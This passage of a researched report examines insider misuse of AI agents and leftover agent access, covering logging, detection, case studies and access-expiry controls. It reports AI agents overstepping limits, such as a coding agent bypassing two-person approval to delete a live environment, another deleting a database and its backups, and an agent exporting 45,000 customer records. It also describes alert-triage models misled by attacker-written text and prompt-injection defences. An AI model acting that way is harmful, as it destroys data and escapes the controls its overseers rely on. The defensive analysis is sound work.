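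Logs also vary in how well they resist tampering, and Nian and colleagues set out four levels. At the lowest, someone can change an entry without leaving a trace. In an append-only log, people can add new entries but can't delete or reorder old ones. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it, so a later alteration breaks the chain. A signed log adds a digital signature that an outsider can check without trusting the system that produced it.

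None of these protections shows that the log is complete. An intact chain of 500 entries is still misleading if the recorder left out the 501st event. Sardianos and colleagues number events as they occur on each channel, so a jump from 1042 to 1044 exposes a missing entry. But the numbering covers only the channels that the recorders monitor. If an insider copies a key and uses it directly, the agent's log may have no gap, and the evidence will be in the target system.

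Numbering also fails if the insider runs the logging system and can renumber the entries. Sardianos and colleagues concede that no design can defeat such a person within a single domain of trust. Defenders can instead keep records under separate control, so that a false entry in one conflicts with a true entry in another. For example, a company could send a copy of the agent platform's log to a team that doesn't administer the platform.

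The six agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs or audit records until a person has reviewed and approved it. Such requests are often innocent, since storage costs money and privacy rules may require an organisation to erase personal data. Legitimate requests can usually wait a day, and review can stop a mistaken or malicious deletion that might be impossible to undo. The log store itself can routinely delete records after a fixed period, so that no agent needs permission to do so.

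An insider who can reduce logging in advance, as makers often can, may not need to delete any logs. The organisation should therefore record changes to logging settings somewhere the maker can't edit, and treat a reduction in logging much like a request to delete logs.

### Warning signs

Even with good records, defenders must decide what to investigate. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to monitor changes to identities and privileges, and to compare the register of approved agents with those actually running. The insider attacks simulated in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) include two more signs, emergency access without an emergency and joint approvals granted within seconds. The table combines these with signs that follow from the routes to residual access described earlier.

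| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Someone renews an agent's access with no current task | The work overran | Whether the agent owner can name the remaining work |
| An agent gains privileges shortly before its maker leaves or moves | Handover | Who will use the new access, and whether they asked for it |
| An agent with no owner remains active | A reorganisation | Who last changed it and who receives its output |
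| A running agent is missing from the register | An experiment | Which credential it uses and who issued it |
| Someone uses emergency access with no recorded incident | Staff have yet to write up the incident | The on-call team's account |
| A second approver accepts within seconds | The two people discussed it beforehand | What the approver actually reviewed |
| Someone relaxes approval rules or logging | Troubleshooting | What the agent did before the settings returned to normal |

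Each sign is weak evidence on its own, especially when someone is leaving, because people often change permissions for honest reasons as they document their agents, transfer them and give colleagues access. An increase in privileges shortly before someone leaves is more worrying if nobody else requested it and the agent sends its output somewhere the departing person can still read.

### How well does detection work?

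Researchers have tested detectors on agents' actions and on employees' behaviour, mostly in separate studies. Misuse of an agent configuration falls between the two.

*TraceAegis* (2025) learns the usual structure of an agent's tool calls and flags calls that come in the wrong order or whose contents don't make sense together. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) records where each input to a tool came from and compares the resulting graph with known legitimate runs. It allows clear matches, blocks clear departures and sends doubtful calls for a further check.

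Detection results vary widely. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reports that TraceAegis scored above 0.94 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed attacks and false alarms, but needed labelled templates for each scenario. Another detector, trained on 35,000 synthetic traces, wrongly flagged 66.7% of benign data. Detectors of this kind compare an agent's actions with its past work, so even one with better scores may miss an insider who has the procurement agent pay the wrong supplier through an ordinary sequence of calls.

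Insider abuse is rare, so accuracy is a misleading measure of how well a system detects it. *Insight-LLM* (2025) uses a standard data set called CERT, in which experts inserted 7,316 abnormal activities among about 32.8 million, or roughly one in 4,500. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested two language models on 381 normal logs and four insider logs. A program that labelled every log normal would have been about 99% accurate on this set while missing all four insider logs. Both models found all four, but one had a false-alarm rate slightly above 10%.

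In *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026), combining several types of evidence before raising an alert cut false alarms on the CERT data from 79.72 to 6.32 a day, which is still about 2,300 a year. The paper calls CERT a real enterprise data set, but Canale and other researchers describe it as synthetic, so performance in a real company could be quite different.

Canale's own study simulated a company of 200 people with 35 types of log and injected 26 types of attack, including insiders abusing privileged access. The recommended system detected 127 of 209 attacks and averaged 5.8 false alarms a day. It detected 88% of attacks of the types Canale had used to tune its rules, but only 17% of attacks of other types. This gap matters for agents because defenders have seen few examples of configuration misuse from which to write rules.

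The simulation also makes attacks easier to detect, because all its logs are available and linked, and its imaginary company faces dozens of attacks a day. On real authentication logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's methods found an authorised mock attack only once, even when allowed 100 false alarms a day. Those logs came from a single source, so the system had little to connect.

Language models can reduce the number of alerts, but they can also dismiss real attacks. When Canale let models dismiss alerts on their own, they removed about 90% of the false alarms but also 31–44% of the attacks that earlier stages had detected. Plausible explanations written in fields that an attacker controlled misled the models more often than direct commands did. A fixed rule that sent the riskiest alerts straight to human analysts largely prevented these losses. With it, the model dismissed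 none of the 25 attacks left to its judgement in the first three simulations, and four of 23 in three new ones.

Finding an attack and identifying the culprit are separate skills. In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) gave ten language models 51 days of simulated company records, in which 106 of 2,904 entries related to insider threats. All ten identified both insiders in the main test, but on records from before any misuse began, the best models flagged one of 48 innocent employees and the worst flagged 39.

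In one part of the test, an insider used a phone call to take over a colleague's account. All ten models detected the attack, but eight also classified the colleague as suspicious or a likely threat. The other two identified that the colleague was working normally on a familiar device at the same time, so the strange session probably belonged to someone else. Flynt used a single simulated company and models from early 2026, and newer models may do better. The mistake still matters because an agent can lead to the same one when it acts in the name of a user who doesn't know its instructions were changed.

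### Why most alerts would be wrong

Even a detector that seems excellent can produce mostly false alarms when abuse is rare. Axelsson described this base-rate problem for intrusion detection in a 2000 paper. Canale cites it as a reason to judge detectors by whether analysts can handle the number of false alarms.

In an invented example, an organisation makes 10,000 changes to its agents' configurations, of which 5 are abusive. Its detector catches 90% of the abusive changes and wrongly flags 2% of the legitimate ones.

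True alerts: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5

False alerts: 9,995 × 0.02 ≈ 200

Share of alerts that are right: 4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 200) ≈ 2.2%

About 98 of every 100 alerts therefore concern an innocent change. The detector is still useful, because a flagged change is about 44 times more likely to be abusive than one picked at random, which has a 0.05% chance. An alert is enough reason to review the change, but it is very weak grounds for accusing the person who made it.

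Even if the detector found all five abusive changes, the share of correct alerts would rise only to 2.4%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would instead raise it to about 31%, because false alerts would fall from 200 to 10.

Defenders can also examine fewer changes. Suppose they run the detector only on the 500 changes that affect privileges, logging or approval rules, and that four of the five abusive changes are among them. They would get 3.6 true alerts and about 10 false ones, so roughly 27% of alerts would be correct. But they would miss an average of 1.4 of the five abusive changes instead of 0.5, mainly because the detector would not check the fifth, perhaps a reworded instruction.

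### Privacy and false accusation

Those 200 false alerts fall mostly on people whose job is to change agents. If 40 makers shared the 10,000 changes equally, each would get about five false alerts without doing anything wrong. A policy of referring anyone with three alerts to human resources would refer nearly the whole team. The number of alerts per person is therefore a bad measure of suspicion unless the organisation adjusts for how much work each person does.

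Monitoring can also intrude on people who never trigger an alert. Prompts and agent memories may contain customers' details, health information or a complaint about a manager. Some insider detection also looks for changes in mood; Flynt's benchmark includes passive-aggressive chat messages as a sign of a disgruntled employee. An organisation worried about its agents can start by checking what changed in a configuration and what the agent did next, which is much less personal.

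Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a limit on how an organisation collects, keeps and redacts evidence. An organisation could respect that limit by storing links between events broadly while restricting how much conversation content it stores. A reviewer could then see that a named request led to a payment under a particular configuration version, but would need separate permission to read the conversation.

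The order of an investigation matters too. Sardianos and colleagues separate what happened, what caused it and who is accountable, and they require stronger evidence before a finding names a person. When an alert flags a change to an agent, the reviewer can first ask the agent's owner whether the change had a purpose, without implying that anyone is under suspicion. If nobody can explain it, the reviewer should then establish whether the person named in the log made the change or somebody else used their account or agent. The employee should have a chance to answer before any sanction, but the organisation may need to suspend the agent's access at once to protect the data, which it can do before deciding who is to blame.

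## Has this happened, and how common are the conditions for it?

None of the five cases below has all three features of the misuse described so far: an insider, an AI agent that the insider configured or directed, and access that kept working after the reason for it had ended.

| Case | Insider? | AI agent? | Access after its purpose ended? | Features matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor on a Pentagon network, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Not reported | 2 |
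| Change to Grok's instructions, 2025 | Probably | A chatbot that posts replies | Not reported | Up to 2 |
| Coupang's signing key, 2025 | Yes, a former employee | No, an ordinary program | Yes, for about a year | 2 |
| Akhter brothers, 2025 | Yes, just fired | No, only an AI tool that gave advice | Yes, for about an hour | 2 |
| Davis Lu's planted code, 2019 | Yes | No | No, but the code ran after the access ended | 1 |

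The full pattern may occur despite the gap. An employer that discovers such misuse may deal with it privately, and an employer whose logs identify only the agent may never discover it.

### A contractor's agent on a Pentagon network

*Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a report by the magazine WIRED. WIRED's sources said that a contractor for the consulting firm Accenture connected a sensitive Defense Department system to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and that the agent then ran on the department's network for two months.

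The contractor reportedly let the agent use the contractor's own login to write code and set up cloud servers. This gave the agent administrative access and let it bypass the normal login controls. Several intelligence agencies used the system, which held sensitive but unclassified information. The agent also needed internet access for its tasks, and it appears to have sent passwords and a network map to an outside website. NIST had flagged that site as high risk because a flaw there could let hackers steer a coding agent into stealing credentials.

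All of this comes from unnamed sources. Accenture told WIRED that an independent investigation had found the allegations without merit, but did not say who carried it out. The Defense Department declined to comment. WIRED's sources also say that Accenture did not initially report the incident to the government, although federal contractors must report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours.

Even if every detail is right, the case involves unapproved access rather than leftover access. The contractor still had the job and apparently wanted help with it. The agent ran for two months, but that period isn't an exposure window, because nobody has reported that the contractor's need for the system ended during that time.

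The case does show how an agent can complicate a later departure. An employer can disable a contractor's login, but it doesn't administer the contractor's personal account with an AI company, so it may be unable to read the agent's history or delete its saved memory there. If the agent has sent passwords elsewhere, the employer also has to change them all.

In the procurement case, the agent's identity hid the employee who asked for a payment. This agent instead worked under the contractor's login, so the system may have recorded its actions as the contractor's own. A search of the logs for non-human identities could easily have missed it.

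### The change to Grok's instructions

The clearest public example of someone changing an AI system's instructions without approval happened at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. On 14 May 2025, someone altered the system prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on the social network X, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that Grok's replies that week included controversial theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that the change broke its policies and bypassed its review process for prompts.

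xAI did not name the person responsible, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* points out. The company's promise to stop employees from changing the prompt without review suggests that an employee did it. An intruder using an employee's account would also fit what xAI has disclosed.

The company published its explanation the day after the change. That was fast, probably in part because Grok, unusually, answers in public, where thousands of strangers could see that something was wrong. If someone changed the procurement agent's instructions in the same way, only a few people would ever see the resulting payments and emails.

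IT-Online reports that xAI promised in its statement to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks to prevent employees from changing a prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to handle bad answers that its automated systems missed.

Only the added checks would prevent a repeat. The monitoring team acts after Grok has posted something, although it can reduce how long the damage lasts. Publication lets outsiders comment on each change, but it helps only if the published text matches the text in use, and someone who bypasses the review process could leave the published copy unchanged. A company could not easily publish an internal agent's instructions, because they may describe its suppliers, spending limits or security rules.

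The added checks look overdue given an earlier incident in February 2025. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee for an unapproved prompt change that made Grok briefly censor sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. By May the company had a review process for prompts, but someone bypassed it.

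xAI is not known to have intended to withdraw the access used in either incident. The incidents show that a short edit to a trusted system's instructions can have wide effects, and that having a review process does not guarantee that edits are reviewed. They provide little evidence about credentials or permissions, because the person used Grok to spread a message, not to reach another system.

### Coupang's signing key

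The strongest example here of access that outlasted a job is the case at Coupang, South Korea's leading online retailer. Claims Journal (2026) reports that a developer left the company in November 2024 and that South Korea's science ministry accused the developer of stealing an internal signing key.

When a customer logs in, the company's software issues an electronic pass and signs it with a signing key. Other systems accept a pass that has a valid signature, so anyone who has the key can forge passes. Government investigators found that the former developer had done this and already knew of weaknesses in the authentication system, according to Asia Business Daily. The gateway server was supposed to admit only users with properly obtained passes, but Biometric Update's *South Korea publishes investigation results into Coupang data breach* reports that the server lacked the checks to verify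 this.

Closing the developer's staff account would not have stopped the forgeries, because the passes appeared to belong to customers. Coupang needed to revoke the key. NHI Management Group, an industry site about non-human identities, says the company never revoked or replaced it after the developer left. The site is a secondary source with a professional interest in the subject, but its account fits the government's finding that lax management of the authentication system was a major cause.

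The exploitation began on 14 April 2025, about five months after the developer's departure. A news report on the website of USTR, the American trade agency, says that Coupang reported discovering a leak on 18 November. The key could therefore have remained useful to the former employee for about a year, and the exploitation went undiscovered for about seven months.

Coupang first estimated that about 4,500 accounts were affected, but the figure later rose to 33.7 million. Part of the remaining dispute is about what counts as a leak. Coupang says the former employee wrote a program that made about 140 million queries, but kept data from only about 3,000 accounts and later deleted it. The government counted everyone whose data the program exposed. Customers may reasonably care about both numbers, since looking up someone's address is an intrusion even if the person keeps no copy.

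Coupang describes the incident as a crime by a former employee against the company and its customers. The privacy regulator put more weight on the company's own conduct. Fortune's *South Korea fines Coupang record 409 million for data breach* (2026) quotes the regulator's chairperson, Kyung Hee Song, who blamed "inadequate basic safety management" and negligence rather than sophisticated hacking. These explanations are compatible, since the former developer chose to use a key that Coupang had left working.

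No AI agent was involved, so the case cannot show how often people misuse agents, but it does show what can happen when one credential creates many identities. Microsoft's agent blueprints have a similar reach but are easier to stop. Someone with a stolen signing key can make passes without requesting them from anyone, whereas a blueprint must request each token from Microsoft's directory, where an administrator can disable the blueprint.

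### Two brothers and one forgotten account

Twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for a Washington company that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and hosted data for some of them. The company discovered that Sohaib had a felony conviction and fired both in an online meeting on 18 February 2025. It removed only one brother's access in time, so what happened next comes close to a controlled comparison.

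According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), the company had disabled Sohaib's Windows account and remote connection by about 4:50 p.m. He tried to get in five minutes later and failed, but Muneeb got in at about the same time. Muneeb began deleting databases at 4:56 and had deleted about 96 by 5:52. Many held records about freedom-of-information requests or sensitive investigations.

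Later events support the outline of the allegations in the indictment. Muneeb pleaded guilty to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud in April 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, which lists a sentencing hearing for 16 December. A jury convicted Sohaib in May of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, among other charges. The department's press release on that verdict, *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, repeats the figure of 96 databases but describes the deletions as taking place over several hours.

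Muneeb's exposure window was about an hour, compared with a year at Coupang, so a quarterly or even daily review would have been useless. The company had removed Sohaib's access promptly, so it evidently knew how, and it needed to do the same for everyone it was firing.

According to the indictment, the brothers asked an AI tool for help when they did not know how to carry out part of the plan, including how to hide what they had done. The tool had no access to the company's systems, and Muneeb carried out the deletions himself using an account the company had forgotten to close. The case therefore shows AI reducing the skill an insider needs, which is a separate problem from an agent that gives the insider access.

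Some of the harm began before the firing. Prosecutors say that more than two weeks earlier, while both were still employed, Sohaib looked up the password of someone who had filed a discrimination complaint and gave it to Muneeb. Muneeb also moved about 5,400 usernames and passwords to computers he controlled. Perfect offboarding on 18 February would have saved the databases, but it could not have undone the earlier disclosure of a password.

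### Code that waited for its author to leave

Davis Lu, a software developer at a company based in Beachwood, Ohio, prepared for his dismissal. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code* says that Lu began sabotaging the company's systems in 2018, after a reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and access. One piece of his code checked whether he was still listed in the company's directory and would lock everybody out if he was not.

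Lu's employer fired him on 9 September 2019 and disabled his credentials, which set off the code and affected thousands of users around the world. The company lost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In August 2025 a judge sentenced Lu to four years in prison.

The company removed Lu's access, and the removal triggered his code. The case is therefore a poor example of residual access, but it is a good example of a narrower concern about agents, which is that a task an insider set up, such as a scheduled run, can start after the insider has left.

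The comparison has limits. Lu's program was fixed, had one destructive effect, and gave him no further control once it ran. A maker who had left the company might be able to give an agent new tasks if it still read messages from outside. But Lu's code needed no continuing contact with him, so blocking his communications would not have stopped it.

Sabotage on this scale is also easy to notice. Thousands of people who cannot log in will complain within minutes, and an agency will notice a missing database. Covert copying attracts less attention, as Coupang's seven-month delay suggests. Court records and news reports probably contain a larger share of the conspicuous cases than of the hard-to-detect ones, such as an insider using a trusted agent to read a few documents each week.

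### Agents with too much authority, but no culprit

The evidence that agents hold excessive or outdated authority is better than the evidence that insiders exploit it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 695 publicly reported failures of AI agents, defined broadly to include chatbots and voice assistants. Several match conditions discussed earlier, but none of the cases described below is a report of an insider deliberately keeping access.

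In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business assigned a bug fix to Kiro, the company's coding agent. Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the two-person approval normally required for changes to live systems. It decided to delete and recreate the environment, and a service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. Amazon later tightened its review requirements. Wang and colleagues observe that the agent inherited the engineer's place in the approval process as well as the engineer's permissions. A malicious engineer could have deliberately used the same arrangement and then blamed the agent.

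Another coding agent, working on a routine task for the software company PocketOS, used a token that was issued for managing internet domains but also allowed the destruction of production systems. The agent deleted the company's main database and all its backups of that storage in about nine seconds. In this case the token already had the excess permission, and the person who issued it may not have known.

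A financial firm's account-reconciliation agent exported 45,000 customer records after someone phrased the request as routine administration, an example of the confused deputy problem. The export required no approval, and the system logged it only after the data had left. An employee could have made such a request as easily as an outsider, but Wang and colleagues do not identify the requester as an insider.

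In an unusual case of residual access, Microsoft's Copilot assistant continued to return content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. Copilot was drawing on stored copies, so removing access to the originals did not stop it. Some copies contained keys, which anyone who found them might have been able to use elsewhere until the owners replaced them.

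### What the count of 44 incidents means

Wang and colleagues placed 44 of the 695 incidents, about 6%, in a category called "overextension of delegated authority". It covers permissions or decisions that a user handed over for one purpose and that gradually spread to others. The category includes the Kiro and Copilot failures and a claim that Apple's Siri recorded conversations when nobody had said its wake phrase. Apple paid $95 million to settle that claim without admitting liability.

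The examples that Wang and colleagues describe involve neither a malicious employee nor a deliberately preserved permission, so the 44 are not evidence of employees abusing agents. They also say that their counts describe public reports, not how often each kind of failure happens, so the 44 do not show that 6% of agents have outdated access.

The way they built the collection explains why. They started with 3,754 records from two public databases of AI incidents, captured in June 2026. They searched for agent products, tags and titles, and had 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They excluded 255 of these, including cases where the agent caused no actual failure and cases where the harm did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it.

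Many insider cases might not pass that test. If a maker tells an agent to copy customer records to a folder and the agent obeys, their interaction has gone as the maker intended, and the failure is between the maker and the employer. Such a case could still enter the collection if its coders counted the affected customers, but the categories were designed for cases in which an agent failed its user.

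The searches also missed some relevant incidents. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records their searches had not selected and found 23 that belonged in the study. If the rest contain the same proportion, the searches missed about 228 incidents, and a complete collection would have had roughly 920 incidents instead of 695. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so the omission affects the counts more than the categories.

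Of the 44 incidents, 28 involved highly autonomous agents, which took the lead in the work, and 16 involved systems whose users took part at each step. The study contains fewer incidents of the first kind overall, so the category makes up about 12% of them and 4% of the second kind. Wang and colleagues rightly draw no conclusion from such differences. Journalists may find a story about an autonomous agent more interesting, and the databases do not record how many agents ran without trouble, so these shares do not show that autonomy triples the risk.

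Public reports also leave out the details most useful for investigating configurations. Wang and colleagues had hoped to distinguish agents by features such as approval requirements, persistence and background execution, but found that reports rarely documented them consistently. An incident report may record that an agent deleted a database, but not who last changed the agent's settings or whether it still needed the permission it used.

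### How to read surveys and scans

Researchers can ask organisations about these missing details directly, but small differences in wording change the answer. The earlier finding that only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a sponsor in all their environments is a share of organisations, so it does not mean that 72% of agents have no sponsor. A company that could trace 99 of its 100 agents would be in the same group as one that could trace none.

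Whether a figure counts organisations or agents matters as much as its wording. Suppose 1,000 organisations have 100 agents each, and 300 of the organisations have one agent without an owner. A survey could accurately report that 30% of organisations have an ownerless agent, while a scan of the same organisations could accurately report that 0.3% of agents have no owner. A company selling software to find ownerless agents has a reason to advertise the higher figure.

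Survey respondents may also be unaware of the problem. A security manager can report a missing offboarding process, but cannot count shadow agents that nobody has registered. An organisation may report more leftover access than others simply because it has searched more thoroughly.

Scans avoid some of this guesswork, since software can count the keys that still work and the permissions attached to them. But a scan can't easily establish what each key is for, so somebody has to ask in order to tell residual access from necessary access. A scan may flag an emergency key that nobody has used for 90 days but that the organisation has good reason to keep. It may also miss residual access that a forgotten schedule keeps in use, like the migration agent's.

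Excess permission is somewhat easier to measure. A scan can compare the permissions an agent has with those it has used over a set period, such as the past six months. Unused permissions are candidates for removal, but which ones count as unused depends on the period. In a six-month scan, an agent that prepares annual accounts would appear to have excess permissions for part of each year.

### Why weak controls are not a rate of misuse

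Even a survey or scan without these problems would measure only the opportunity for misuse. An insider would still have to know about the access, be able to reach it and decide to use it. Most people who could abuse leftover access never do. A forgotten key may be available to dozens of employees or to none, depending on where it is stored.

Suppose 400 of 1,000 organisations have leftover agent access that an insider could use. If the chance of misuse in each is one in 1,000 per year, there will be 0.4 cases a year on average. If the chance is one in 20, there will be 20 cases a year on average. A survey of leftover access would give the same 40% either way, although misuse is fifty times as common in the second scenario.

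Public cases cannot easily show whether the low or the high rate is correct. Suppose that organisations detect one case in ten and that one detected case in four becomes public. The low rate would then produce an average of 0.01 public cases a year and the high rate 0.5. The chance of seeing no public case in a given year would be about 99% at the low rate and 61% at the high rate. A year without a public case would therefore favour the low rate by a factor of only about 1.6.

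These numbers are invented, and real organisations would differ in their chance of detecting misuse. Those with no assigned owners for their agents, poor logs and slow offboarding would probably have more opportunities for misuse and be less able to notice it. Organisations with good records might then report most of the known cases, and anyone counting only those reports could conclude that better controls were associated with more misuse.

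## How can an agent's access be made to end on time?

Organisations can't easily tell which employees would misuse leftover access, but they can shorten the time it lasts. An agent's access can end when a date arrives, a task closes, a check fails, an administrator revokes the credential, or a controlling process stops confirming the access. Each of these methods fails if the event it relies on never happens.

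### Short-lived credentials and just-in-time access

The simplest method is to put an expiry time in the credential. An identity service gives the agent a token that expires after a set time, such as one hour, and the systems the agent uses reject it after that. If the agent has more work to do, it requests another token, which the identity service can refuse to issue. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) gives typical lifetimes of 15 to 60 minutes for OAuth access tokens and 5 to 15 minutes for short-lived certificates.

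A short token lifetime limits what a former maker can do with a copied token, but it does little to limit the agent's own access if software keeps renewing the token. A one-hour token that is renewed for 90 days gives the agent much the same access as a 90-day key.

Just-in-time access ties each token to a task. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes how a credential broker can do this:

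1. The software that starts the agent asks the broker for the access that the task needs.
2. The broker compares the request with a permission ceiling, the most that the application may ever receive.
3. If the request is within the ceiling, the broker issues a token for that agent and that task only.

Between tasks, the agent has no privileges for anyone to misuse. But if the broker accepts any request within the ceiling, an insider who can start a task can also obtain access. The broker can guard against this by requiring separate evidence that the task exists, such as an open work order that someone else approved.

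### When a revoked token still works

Revocation is meant to end access before the expiry time, but a revoked token can still be accepted for a while. Some systems check each token with the issuer every time they receive it, so revocation takes effect immediately. Others check only the token's signature and expiry time. This is faster and works when the issuer is offline, but these systems accept a revoked token until it expires. A system that checks with the issuer can also accept a revoked token if it reuses an earlier response or allows requests when it can't reach the issuer.

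An hour's delay in ending access matters more with an agent than with a person, because an agent can do more in that time. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) measures the damage in operations instead of minutes. At one request per second, a typical human rate in the paper, a 60-second delay allows 60 unauthorised operations. An agent making 100 requests per second could carry out 6,000 in the same minute, or 360,000 during the life of a one-hour token.

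*Identity Management for Agentic AI* therefore suggests limiting the number of operations a credential allows. If the migration agent's token covered 50,000 record updates, the agent could make no more than that with it, even if the token were revoked late. A limit is less useful when a single operation, such as deleting a database, can do all the damage.

Delegation can also delay the end of access, because revoking an agent's token does not cancel the tokens it has passed to sub-agents if the target systems check those tokens without contacting the issuer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls this problem "largely unsolved" and recommends the Shared Signals Framework, a standard that lets systems notify one another of security events in near real time. These notices help only at systems that receive them and act on them.

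### Limiting permission to one task

An expiry time limits how long an agent keeps its permissions, but not how many it has before then. *CreepScope* (2026) compares three ways of granting permissions. A task-long grant makes every permission available from the start. An on-demand grant adds each permission when the agent needs it, but doesn't take it away afterwards. A step lease withdraws each permission as soon as the step that needed it ends.

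The researchers replayed fixed sequences of actions and counted stale "capability-steps", one for each step that a permission stayed open after its last use. Task-long and on-demand grants both left an average of 13, while step leases left none. Granting access only when an agent needs it therefore solves only part of the problem, because someone or something still has to revoke the access.

Two tokens with the same expiry time can also differ in what they allow. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) compares a broad token with one that lists the actions and resources a task needs. The service checks each request against the list, which the model can't extend. Another version ties the token to a private key. It passed all eight tests, including one that used a stolen token without the key. This would stop a former maker who had copied only the token, but not one who had also copied the key.

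Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, limit permission to the exact details of a task. Their system, PAuth, works as follows:

1. The user signs a written task, so the agent can't alter it.
2. Each server that the task involves uses a language model to translate the text into a short program. Ordinary software then works out which calls that server should expect.
3. When the agent makes a call, the server compares the amount, recipient and conditions with what it expects.
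4. If a value comes from another server, that server signs it, so the agent can't make it up.
5. If anything doesn't match, the server asks the user.

In one example, a user wants to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. Citi reports a balance of $1,200, so Chase accepts a $300 payment to Citi. Chase asks the user before paying $301 or paying anyone else. An ordinary OAuth permission to make transfers would allow all of these payments.

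Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 calls that deviated from them, for example by changing a recipient. PAuth stopped all 634 calls and, when the task descriptions were complete, let all 100 tasks through without a question. With the original descriptions, 29 of the 100 tasks led to a question because their descriptions left out a detail or referred to a file. The translation cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task, and each server involved pays for its own. Every server also receives the text of the whole task, which may reveal more than the user would like.

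PAuth is designed so that no permission remains when the task is complete. This depends on the server keeping sessions separate. Otherwise, an agent could repeat an approved call in a later session.

### Checking every action

Checking an agent's access anew at every action prevents it from relying on an old "allow" decision. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend deciding centrally whether policy allows each action an agent takes.

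*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) puts such a check between the agent and its tools. A policy lists the tools the agent may use and the inputs it may give them. For example, it might let the agent send Slack messages, but only to Alice. Ordinary software applies the policy to every call and blocks anything the policy doesn't cover.

A language model writes the agent's first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Before a change takes effect, a solver (a program that tests logical statements) checks whether the new policy would allow anything the old one did not. A change that only removes permissions takes effect automatically, while one that adds any needs approval.

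Shi and colleagues tested Progent against instructions hidden in material that agents read. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, another benchmark. In both tests the system approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. On AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion. The agents completed about as many tasks as they did without Progent, but writing and updating the policies takes extra calls to a language model.

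Progent prevents an agent's permissions from growing without approval, but it doesn't guarantee that a permission ends after its last use. In the paper's main example, the agent reads some emails and then posts a summary to Slack. The policy still lets it read those emails while it posts the summary, although it no longer needs to.

### Closing a grant when its work is done

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) addresses that problem in coding agents with a system called Portico. Before the task begins, someone writes a contract that lists what the agent can use from the start, what it may request, what it may never use, and which events end each grant.

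Suppose an agent has to add a timeout setting to one file and then extend the change to a second. It starts with access to only the first file. When it requests the second, Portico checks the contract and issues a temporary handle, a reference that works only for that file and that grant. The agent edits the file, the tests pass, and Portico cancels the handle before the agent's next step. The tests count as evidence because Portico runs them itself. The grant doesn't change if the agent merely writes that it has finished or needs more time.

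Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that issued the same grants but never cancelled them. Both completed the work in all 10 runs. Afterwards, Portico blocked all 10 attempts to reuse the access, while the other version allowed all 10. In six further cases, which included changing files and sending data over the network, Portico blocked every late action and the other version carried out every one. These results are good evidence that the cancellation works, but they don't measure how often attackers exploit leftover access, because each test included an attempt to reuse it.

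Agents completed fewer runs with Portico. In a set of tasks that often needed extra files, they completed 161 of 185, compared with 180 of 185 for agents with a fixed list of permissions. Another comparison, on real software projects, gives a better idea of how cancelling grants affects completion. Agents completed 31 of 42 runs with Portico and all 42 when grants lasted for the whole task. Some contracts ended a grant too early or provided no way to reopen it, and some agents failed to ask again. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long it takes to write a contract.

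Timing can also leave a small gap, because an action that Portico permitted before the grant closed may still go ahead afterward unless the system checks the handle again immediately before carrying it out.

### Access that lapses without confirmation

Revoking a token normally means getting a message to the right systems. Deochake's protocol avoids this by making an agent's access depend on regular confirmation from its parent, the process that created it. With the recommended settings, it works like this:

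1. Every 10 seconds, the parent signs a short message, the heartbeat, and sends it to its sub-agents.
2. Each sub-agent attaches its latest heartbeat to every request.
3. The target system verifies the parent's signature and uses its own clock to check that the heartbeat is no more than 30 seconds old.
4. If the parent stops, the last heartbeat soon becomes too old, and the target system refuses the sub-agent's requests.

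Deochake proves a limit on how long a sub-agent's access can continue after its parent stops:

remaining access ≤ maximum heartbeat age + heartbeat interval + clock error

With the recommended settings, the limit is 30 + 10 = 40 seconds, plus any clock error. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds in a test. A one-hour token could last 90 times as long as that limit.

Another test used five working agents and shorter settings, with a 20-second limit. After Deochake stopped the parent, agents with ordinary one-hour tokens made 175 more tool calls in about 45 seconds, and their tokens had almost an hour left. Agents that needed heartbeats made 48 more calls in about 12 seconds and then none. Forty-eight calls could still do serious harm, so even with a short window, it is necessary to limit what each call can do.

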